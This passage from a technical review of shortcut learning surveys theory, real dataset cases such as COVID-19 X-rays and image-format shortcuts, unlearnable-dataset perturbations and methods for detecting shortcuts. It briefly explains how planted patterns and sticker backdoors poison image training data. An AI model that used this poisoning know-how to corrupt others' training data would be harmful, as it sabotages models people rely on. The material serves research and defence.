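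The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, inputs of +1 and −1, a fresh batch at every step, and one shortcut competing with one intended feature. It does not rule out that the network would learn XOR with much longer training. The shortcut is much simpler than the intended rule, so the result does not apply to two features of similar complexity.

### Earlier explanations

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature alone allows. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a "slab" feature, in which the classes occupy alternating bands, needs more.

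One proof shows that a network with one hidden layer puts about √*d* times more weight on a linear feature than on a three-band slab feature when both always predict the label. The linear feature, the simpler of the two, is a perfect shortcut here because it has no counterexamples. But the proof covers only a constant number of training steps and assumes that only the first layer of weights is trained, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers for as long as the network would need to learn the intended rule on its own.

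Experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that the preference for simple features can persist. They stacked pictures of handwritten digits on top of photographs, so that a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle with a random one did not change their predictions, although a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, one simple feature outweighed 249 complex ones. Networks can even rely on a simple feature when it is less reliable than a complex one. Networks that could reach 100% accuracy with seven-band slab features stayed at about 95% when the data also contained a linear feature that was right 95% of the time. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because each had learned the same simple feature.

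In these demonstrations, the experimenters decide what the features in the data are. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out this limitation and give a more general definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

Gradient starvation explains why a network may fail to learn the second feature later. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength under the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a very wide network as linear in its weights.

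An experiment with two classes of points in a plane illustrates the effect. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, it learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored the vertical coordinate. A penalty on large output scores, called spectral decoupling, restored the curved boundary, but longer training, a different optimiser and the usual penalties on complexity did not.

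Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that simplicity bias describes only early training and cannot explain why a network learns one linear feature over another. They attribute this to a bias towards large margins. When a linear model can separate the classes, ordinary training moves it towards the boundary with the largest gap on either side. Finding that boundary is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A feature with large numerical values needs only a small weight to reach that margin, so training favours it.

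### A worked example

The two-weight model of birds and backgrounds from the previous section shows how these explanations fit together. Suppose the background takes the values +10 and −10, while the bird keeps +1 and −1. If both weights start at zero, each training example changes the background weight *w_s* ten times as much as the bird weight *w_b*. The table compares three pairs of weights that give a waterbird on water a score of 5, one of which is the pair that training reaches.

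| Weights | *w_s* | *w_b* (bird) | Length of weight vector | Score, waterbird on water | Score, waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by gradient descent | 0.495 | 0.050 | 0.498 | 5 | −4.9 |
| Background only | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 5 | −5 |
| Bird only | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Gradient descent finds the shortest weight vector that gives a score of 5, so the larger feature gets most of the weight. The background contributes 4.95 to the score and the bird 0.05. With the usual logistic loss, an example with a margin of 5 produces a gradient about 75 times smaller than at the start of training. Because the background already fits the examples, little gradient remains to increase the bird's weight, and training nearly stops with that weight at a hundredth of what the bird-only rule needs. The model therefore misclassifies a waterbird on land with high confidence.

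As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose aiming for equal margins instead of large ones. Their loss functions decrease as an example's margin rises to a set value and increase beyond it. They test four versions, one of which is spectral decoupling. On the original Waterbirds, average worst-group accuracy over two runs rose from 70.8% with ERM to between 75.9% and 80.5%. When they selected models without background labels, it rose from 69.1% to between 74.5% and 78.7%.

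Equal margins help because of the counterexamples. In the two-weight model, a margin of *m* on every example requires

- 10*w_s* + *w_b* = *m* on ordinary examples
- −10*w_s* + *w_b* = *m* on counterexamples

Both equations hold only if *w_s* = 0, so the model has to use the bird. In Waterbirds-100% only the equation for ordinary examples applies, and all three rows of the table satisfy it with *m* = 5. The remedy works only if the training set contains counterexamples, though nobody has to identify them.

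### Experiments with equally predictive cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested this choice directly in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using computer-generated images of simple objects that vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, all four cues varied together across three classes, so each was enough to predict the label. The test set contained every combination of cues. They scored each network on it four times, once with each cue as the correct label. A network that used only colour would score 100% on colour and 33.3%, or chance, on each of the others.

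One study trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The feedforward network and the transformer were at chance on the other features, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation, in decreasing order. The ranking hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on size.

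To explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% training error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 parameters were not enough for orientation. They argue that simple rules correspond to a much larger share of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to produce a simple rule.

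Two further tests support this. In the first, the weights of trained networks were disturbed and the networks were trained again on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew, while colour networks returned to colour. In the second, continuous paths of weight settings connected a colour network to an orientation network with training loss near zero throughout, and the networks along most of the path still classified by colour.

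When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label in photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age, but no cue dominated. The networks were perfectly accurate on test images that kept the training correlation. None of the three cues fully explained this accuracy, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled. Balancing the known features may therefore still leave an unknown one that predicts the label.

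*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. The researchers generated data from two noisy features and made one more available by multiplying its values. When each feature was right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough multiplier, they did so even when it was less predictive. For instance, networks relied too heavily on a feature that was right 85% of the time and 64 times larger than the other.

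The same happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the area of each shape replaced the multiplier. An image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide. This may partly explain why backgrounds make such effective shortcuts in bird pictures, where they usually fill more of the image than the bird. In Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues improved accuracy on counterexamples by enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour.

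Linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the worked example above. The difference is probably due to noise in the features. When both features sometimes fail to predict the label, one combination of them fits the data best, and a linear model can find it whatever their scale. When neither ever fails, many combinations fit equally well, and scale can determine which one the model learns. An experiment with noisy features may therefore underestimate how much availability matters for a perfect shortcut.

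Predictivity can itself affect availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as it matched the label more often. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for a network to learn the shortcut first:

*β_s*(2*α* − 1) > *β_c*

where *β_s* and *β_c* are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and *α* is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. At 95%, as in the original Waterbirds, the shortcut's effective strength is 0.9*β_s*. For a perfect shortcut it is the full *β_s*, so the stronger feature comes first.

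Which feature the network learns also depends on how noisy each one is. Yang and colleagues prove that, a little later in training, the intended feature contributes at most about √2 × *R_s*/*R_c* to the output of a two-layer network, where *R_s* and *R_c* are the noise-to-signal ratios of the shortcut and the intended feature. If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the intended feature's, the bound is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. The theorem assumes that counterexamples to the shortcut are rare or absent.

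### Architecture and pretraining

Changing the architecture seems to affect the strength of the preference more than its direction. Scimeca and colleagues found that three very different networks all favoured colour most, and the four networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits and vehicles all relied on the digit. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that two older image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, both favoured colour over shape and shape over texture when pairs of these features were equally predictive. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found that the bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear neurons than in linear ones. Changing the architecture could therefore weaken the preference, but switching between standard image networks is unlikely to reverse it.

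Pretraining could matter more, since a network that has already learned to recognise birds may extract them more easily, but the evidence is limited. Hermann and colleagues found that the availability of the background still influenced networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. However, in their main Waterbirds experiments the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time and the background had exceptions, so these results do not show which feature a pretrained network would rely on if both were perfect predictors.

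Hermann and Lampinen suggest a way to predict, with little compute, which feature a network will favour. They trained a linear classifier to identify each feature from the internal activity of an untrained network. Colour was easiest to identify, then shape, then texture, which matches the order of preference after training. The same test on a pretrained network might indicate whether it is likely to favour the bird, although their results cover only networks trained from scratch.

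### Whether the network still represents the intended feature

A network that relies on the background may still represent the bird in its hidden layers, and last-layer retraining depends on this. There is good evidence that networks do this with soft shortcuts, since the method could not do as well as it does on the original Waterbirds if the hidden layers carried no information about the birds.

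In the XOR simulations with enough counterexamples, the hidden neurons split into two sets, one for the XOR rule and one for the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar say that this supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining, which may work by giving more weight to the XOR neurons. They note that *Complexity Matters* (2024) also found this separation in an earlier study of how networks learn spurious features. But they prove that when the correlation is maximally strong, the XOR weights stay close to their small starting values, so last-layer retraining may have no XOR neurons to give more weight to.

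Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, then fitted decoders to its hidden layers. Colour was almost perfectly decodable. Shape was much less decodable, and in two of the layers it was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were the two perfect predictors, texture was at a similar disadvantage. Training can therefore weaken a network's representation of a feature that predicts every label correctly.

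Their experiment with an XOR feature is closer to the theorem. The XOR feature was right 90% of the time, and the experimenters varied the reliability of an easy linear feature. Networks already relied more on the easy feature when it was right only 80% of the time. The XOR feature could be reliably decoded only from networks that used it, and more powerful nonlinear decoders did little better.

Hermann and Lampinen could often still partly decode the unused feature, however, and even untrained networks carry a good deal of information. In one of their datasets, where small letters form a larger letter, a decoder identified either letter more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% by chance. Retraining the last layer might therefore recover some information about the intended feature even after complete suppression, though probably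 less than a network trained on that feature would provide. A pretrained network may retain more, because it starts with features learned from other data, while the suppression theorems assume random starting weights.

Measuring how much information a network retains about the feature it doesn't use also requires extra data. Hermann and Lampinen could test for shape separately from colour because they had generated every combination of the two. In Waterbirds-100%, the background always matches the bird label, so a decoder trained on those labels could score 100% by using the background, even if the network had kept nothing about the birds.

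## Cases in real datasets, accidental and deliberate

Researchers have found perfect or nearly perfect shortcuts in widely used datasets of chest X-rays, photographs and voice recordings. In the clearest cases, the dataset's builders took each class from a different source. Other researchers create perfect shortcuts on purpose, to stop strangers from training models on their pictures.

### COVID-19 X-rays

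In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset like those behind the reports. The positive images came from a public repository of 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays at a single American hospital. Each source supplied only one label, so the source was a perfect shortcut.

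A network receives only the image, but the images carried traces of their source. The letters marking the patient's left or right side differed in style, some of the published figures contained arrows, and the patients' shoulders were at different heights in the frame. A network can combine these traces, so no single one has to match the label in every image.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

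DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out what the networks were using. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect.

The Spanish images had a similar flaw. The negative images came from one hospital, and the positive images came from several hospitals in the same region at a different time. Networks trained on this dataset also did well on its held-out images and poorly on the other dataset, so drawing both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

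The fall in performance probably understates how much the networks relied on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on the outside data. The Spanish X-rays also weren't true counterexamples, because they didn't come from COVID-19 patients at the American hospital. They test how the networks perform when the source's traces change, but not when those traces point to the wrong diagnosis.

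One popular remedy, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a network to represent images from different sources in the same way. DeGrave and colleagues note that this cannot work when source and diagnosis coincide. Independence penalties face the same obstacle in Waterbirds-100%. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave judged that clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research.

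### Real and generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images can learn to recognise a file format instead. The photographs in their training data are usually JPEGs, which save space by discarding fine detail, while the generated images are usually PNGs, which discard nothing. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues examined six datasets for training such detectors in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024). In five of them, all the real images were JPEGs and all the generated ones were PNGs, so compression traces were a perfect shortcut.

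Researchers tested detectors on GenImage, which combines photographs from ImageNet with the output of eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images, the detectors began to classify them as real. Compression might have erased the generators' traces, so the researchers also tested a detector on uncompressed real photographs. It classified 80.5% of them as real, compared with 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs have no generator traces to lose, so the detector must have treated compression itself as a sign that an image was real.

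This shortcut was easy to remove. Grommelt and colleagues trained new detectors on photographs that all had the same JPEG quality and on generated images compressed to that quality. On lightly compressed test images, average accuracy rose from 53.9%, little better than guessing, to 67.2%.

They then dealt with image size, a strong but imperfect shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while photographs vary. They matched the sizes as well as the compression, which cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Average accuracy across generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. (The comparison is not quite even, because they also compressed the PNG test images for the new detectors.)

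The standard test of a GenImage detector, which trains it on one generator's images and tests it on another's, could not expose the format shortcut because every part of GenImage had it. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) repeats the warning about formats and reports results separately for datasets with uncompressed photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses test data with both classes in raw format. Other differences may remain. Grommelt and colleagues point out that some generators put a hidden watermark in their output, and that a generator's training photographs may differ in style from those in ImageNet.

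### Silence, chest drains and press speed

The length of silence is a strong but imperfect shortcut in ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for detecting synthetic speech. Genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end, since developers usually design speech synthesisers to produce none. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues noticed the difference while training their own detectors and reported it in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021). They gave a small network only the length of each recording's opening silence. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

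Detectors that received the whole recording also depended on the silence. One detector's error rate rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when the team trimmed the silences from the test recordings. These figures overstate the role of the length of the silence, because trimming also removes the faint background noise it contains. As Müller and colleagues say, a synthesiser may fail to imitate this noise, and a detector may legitimately use it.

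Chest drains are another imperfect shortcut. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in an X-ray suggests somebody has already made the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers did worse on two large X-ray collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. Patients who have not yet been treated have a collapsed lung but no drain, and a diagnosis would be most useful for them.

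Shortcuts also occur outside images and sound. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models that predicted the quality of sheet-metal products from sensor data. The models relied on production speed instead of the forces on the metal.

### Collecting each class separately

The X-ray source and the image format became perfect shortcuts because the images in each class were produced separately. When the classes come from different places, every consistent difference in equipment, software or habit also separates the classes, including differences that nobody recorded. DeGrave and colleagues note that researchers had combined sources in similar ways for COVID-19 detection in CT scans and for other medical imaging tasks.

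A shortcut is easier to remove if someone can change it without changing the label. Once somebody suspects the image format, a short program can save every photograph and generated image at the same JPEG quality, but no similar program can turn an old American X-ray into the image another hospital would have taken. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the system will later receive, which in practice means X-raying patients with and without the disease on the same machines.

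These cases don't show how common perfect shortcuts are. Researchers publish the shortcuts they find, but rarely count the datasets they checked without finding one. *Fake or JPEG?* gives a count, five datasets out of six, but it covers only one field. Many cases could also go unnoticed, because popular public datasets get more scrutiny than companies' private data and people more easily notice shortcuts they can name. But researchers would seldom write a paper about a network that learned the intended feature despite a perfect shortcut, so the published cases may exaggerate how often such shortcuts do harm. An estimate would require a random sample of datasets and a reliable way to check each one.

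### Unlearnable datasets

Someone who publishes a collection of images can add a faint pattern to each one that reveals its class. A network trained on the collection learns the patterns and then fails on ordinary images, which lack them. Publishers do this to make the images useless to anyone who trains on them without permission, such as a company building a face recognition system. Researchers call such collections unlearnable datasets, and the technique an availability attack. Many methods change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people do not notice.

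A well-known method, error-minimising noise, chooses a pattern *δ_i* for each image *x_i* with label *y_i*, together with a network *f*, so as to minimise

sum over *i* of *loss*(*f*(*x_i* + *δ_i*), *y_i*)

while keeping every entry of *δ_i* within the limit. Ordinary training adjusts only the network, but here the owner adjusts the images as well, until their labels are very easy to predict. A network that later trains on these images soon has almost no loss, so it learns little about the objects.

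Other methods have quite different objectives. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the methods have in common. They fitted a linear classifier to the patterns without the pictures for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy on four of five sets of patterns and 91.5% on the fifth. On clean pictures it reached only 49.9%.

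They then tested the reverse by generating simple random patterns that a linear classifier could separate, without using any picture or network. A network trained on pictures with these patterns scored 13.5% on clean test pictures, compared with 94.7% when trained on clean pictures. Guessing gives 10%. The patterns took less than three seconds to generate, while error-minimising noise took about an hour.

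Such faint patterns win, despite the evidence that networks prefer larger features, because their effect adds up across the pixels. The size of this effect can be roughly calculated for a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a class's pattern raises or lowers each number by 8/255, at random. In a linear filter with weights of +1 and −1 that match the pattern, the pattern contributes 3,072 × 8/255 = 96 to the output. The picture underneath contributes a more or less random amount of about 0.25 × √3,072 = 14, where 0.25 is the typical spread of the numbers. The pattern's contribution is therefore about seven times as large as the picture's.

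The protection depends on the shortcut being perfect. When Yu and colleagues added patterns to 80% of the training pictures, a network scored 86.3%, compared with 86.5% when it trained on the clean 20% alone, so adding the altered pictures made almost no difference. Because every class included clean pictures, each pattern was only a semi-perfect shortcut, and the network still had to learn the objects. The method works better for someone who controls a whole class. In a face dataset of 10,575 people, Yu and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50. A network identified those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time.

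### What networks still learn

A network that fails on clean pictures may still have learned something about the objects. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10, then retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean pictures. As a baseline, they trained only the last layer of an untrained network on clean pictures, which gave 36.0% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures for six of the versions, along with two countermeasures.

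| Pattern in the training pictures | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.0% | 66.8% | 90.4% | 86.4% |
| Error-minimising, one per class | 14.5% | 34.1% | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Error-minimising, one per picture | 24.6% | 39.6% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| A single changed pixel, same for the class | 15.4% | 47.7% | 87.9% | 11.8% |
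| Adversarial, one per picture | 8.0% | 70.0% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| Autoregressive, one per picture | 13.8% | 58.7% | 13.0% | 84.1% |

Retraining beat the baseline by at least 10 percentage points for six of the eleven versions. After training with error-minimising noise in one pattern per class, however, the network's features were slightly less useful than those of an untrained network. Even perfect shortcuts therefore vary a good deal in how far they suppress the intended feature. The figures are optimistic because they come from the best point in training. With random noise, the useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and later faded. The 5,000 clean pictures also supply the information that the unlearnable dataset lacks.

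The autoregressive patterns complicate Yu and colleagues' explanation. A linear classifier fitted to these patterns reached only 39.6% accuracy, lower than on clean pictures, yet the patterns ruin ordinary training just as thoroughly. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate them, so patterns need to be easy for a network to learn, but not necessarily for a linear classifier.

Projection, the method that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose, needs no clean pictures. It fits a linear classifier to the altered pictures and then removes from each picture the directions that the classifier uses:

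*X_r* = *X* − *QQ*ᵀ*X*

Here *X* holds the pictures, and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the classifier's weights. The method works well when every picture in a class has the same pattern. It needs no extra data, but it assumes that whatever is most useful to a linear classifier is not the content of the picture. That is reasonable for photographs of animals and vehicles, where the method lowers accuracy on clean data by about 4 points. It would be a bad assumption for sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones, because color is what distinguishes them.

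Adversarial training makes small changes to each picture, chosen to increase the network's loss, and these changes can cancel a faint pattern. It fails against the single changed pixel because that change is larger than the ones it makes. It also takes much more computation than projection and lowers accuracy on clean data by about 7 points.

### Compression, pretraining and the position in 2026

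Ordinary image compression undoes many of these patterns. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested it against 12 methods and restored average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73%. The owner has to hide the pattern in detail that people do not notice, and JPEG discards much of that detail. Converting images to grayscale removes patterns made of slight colour shifts, and both operations preserve most of the object's shape.

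Pretraining also weakens the protection. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained network on altered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 61.8% after training on images with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.1% after training on clean images. Across six existing protection methods, accuracy ranged from 23.2% to 82.7%. It fell steadily as they replaced the pretrained layers one by one with randomly initialised ones.

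This is direct evidence that pretraining can lead a network to the intended feature even when a shortcut fits every training example. But the COVID-19 networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, and they still relied on side markers. Like CIFAR-10, ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, but it would have taught a network little about diseased lungs.

Li and colleagues also restored the protection with a method called BAIT. It first trains a pretrained network on pictures that carry their own class's pattern. It then adjusts the patterns so that when a picture carries another class's pattern, the network predicts that other class. A pattern that can override the picture in this way is hard for a pretrained network to ignore, and accuracy fell to 14.4%.

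Work on both the patterns and the countermeasures continued through 2026. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a way to construct patterns using only linear classifiers, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) lists new work on patterns that withstand image transformations. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) presents a countermeasure that fits a network to the altered images, then searches for combinations of up to 18 transformations, such as blurring and shearing, that most increase the network's loss. Training with these combinations restored accuracy to 80.0% for error-minimising noise, compared with 77.3% for random combinations, but random combinations did better for two other kinds of pattern.

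The owner of the pictures is at a disadvantage. As Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, nobody can alter a picture after publishing it, so its pattern has to withstand every countermeasure invented later.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is also a planted shortcut, but it usually affects only a small part of the training data. Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to 1% of the pictures in a bird dataset and labels them "landbird". The network learns about birds from the other 99% and also learns that a sticker means "landbird". It does well on ordinary test pictures but fails when the attacker adds the sticker to a waterbird. A network trained on an unlearnable dataset instead fails when the pattern is missing, so a test on a few clean pictures exposes the problem.

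The sticker is a semi-perfect shortcut, because most landbirds do not have one. Investigators can compare landbird pictures with and without it, and may notice that some of those with stickers show ducks. They cannot make this comparison in an unlearnable dataset in which every picture has a pattern.

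## Tests of detection methods that do not need counterexamples

A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds makes no mistakes that would reveal this shortcut on held-out pictures from Waterbirds-100%, so methods that rely on mistakes or minority groups cannot detect it. Other methods hide part of the input, inspect the network, edit the pictures or add data from other sources. All of them use information that the training labels do not contain, such as which pixels belong to the bird.

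### Training on the part that should not matter

One test is to delete the part of the input that should matter and train a new network on the rest. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, combined the repository that supplied most papers' COVID-19 images with three other collections of chest X-rays. They blacked out a large square in the middle of each image, which hid most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet to identify which collection the image came from. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image from one collection above a random image from another; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.93, 0.99 and 0.99 for the COVID-19 repository against each of the others. A COVID-19 detector trained on such a mixture could therefore have scored well without using most of the lung area.

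A high score on partial input proves that the data contain a usable artefact, but not that a network trained on the whole input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both. Srikanth and Rudinger then took 300 pairs that the one-sentence model or a simple word-based model had got right, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. The two-sentence model gave the new answer about 73% of the time, so it was mostly using both sentences. It did worst, at 42%, when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows".

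*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that reliance on such artefacts varies with the task and the data. The artefact in the sentence pairs was also imperfect, since a partial-input score of 70% leaves many examples that a model can fit only by reading the first sentence. There are no such examples when the shortcut is perfect, so a partial-input score near 100% is a more serious warning.

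Networks trained on brain scans, too, relied little on a shortcut available in the data. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) examines a public collection of 7,216 images, divided into three tumour classes and one tumour-free class. Nearly all the tumour-free images come from one source. Simple classifiers trained only on the area outside the brain, using features from pretrained networks, reached 84% to 89% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But networks fine-tuned on whole images lost only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers removed the background. When the researchers removed the brain instead, accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%.

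These networks relied mainly on the brain region, though not necessarily on the tumours. A scanner's contrast and resolution affect the brain as much as the background. The researchers used the networks' internal representations to predict which of two sources a tumour image came from, and were right 82% to 86% of the time. Always naming the larger source would have been right 71% of the time.

A low partial-input score also does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset of sentence pairs with a code word in each sentence. Neither word identifies the label alone, but the two together do. In the strictest version, a model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model that sees both can use the code words to label every pair correctly without understanding the sentences.

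The way an experimenter hides the important part of an image also matters, because blacking out a duck leaves a duck-shaped hole. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a study of systems that identify individual jaguars, avoids this by using an image generator to fill the hole with plausible vegetation. The researchers made three versions of each picture to check that the result did not depend on what the generator drew.

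### Explanation maps

An explanation map marks the pixels that seem to have contributed most to a network's prediction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes how Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided the tedium of reading thousands of these maps by sorting them into clusters of similar ones and showing the clusters to a person. A photographer's tag that appears on only some of a class's pictures should produce its own cluster. A perfect shortcut may not, since every map for the class could highlight it, but a person can still notice that all the maps highlight the same feature, such as water.

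That assumes the maps are accurate. The brain-scan study had radiologists' outlines of the tumours for 165 test images. The brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of them, whichever network and method the researchers used. For three of the networks, one common type of map put 33% to 42% of its total brightness in the outer tenth of the image. Removing the background had hardly changed these networks' accuracy, so someone who trusted the maps would have wrongly suspected a shortcut at the edges of the image.

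### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Published demonstrations often show a heatmap highlighting a shortcut the researchers already knew about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who has no particular shortcut in mind. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

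They checked that each network relied on the added signal. They took images without the signal that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class that had carried it in training. They counted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the three signals.

They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using four methods and a similarity score. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

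| Comparison | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map of an image with the signal, against a map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Maps from the shortcut network and the normal network, images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Maps from the shortcut network and the normal network, images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible tag if the user looks at an image that has one. They failed to reveal reliance on the blur, even in images that had it. The second row represents a user who happens to look only at images without the signal, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. For the tag, three of the four methods gave only weak similarity, so the maps had changed, but a developer with a single network has no normal network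 to compare it with.

Heatmaps also raised false alarms. On dog pictures with a tag, the simplest method's maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

Two other explanation methods had similar limits. Concept activation testing, or TCAV, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept defined by the user's example images. When the experimenters tested for the shortcuts directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not reliably distinguish the two networks. Influence functions rank training images by how much they affect a prediction. They identified tagged training images only if the user began with a tagged test image.

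The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
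|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that received a warning and saw concept scores rejected the shortcut classifier. Heatmaps and concept scores helped somewhat even without a warning, since unwarned participants rated the shortcut classifier a point lower than the normal one, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from installing a faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues, more optimistically, that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

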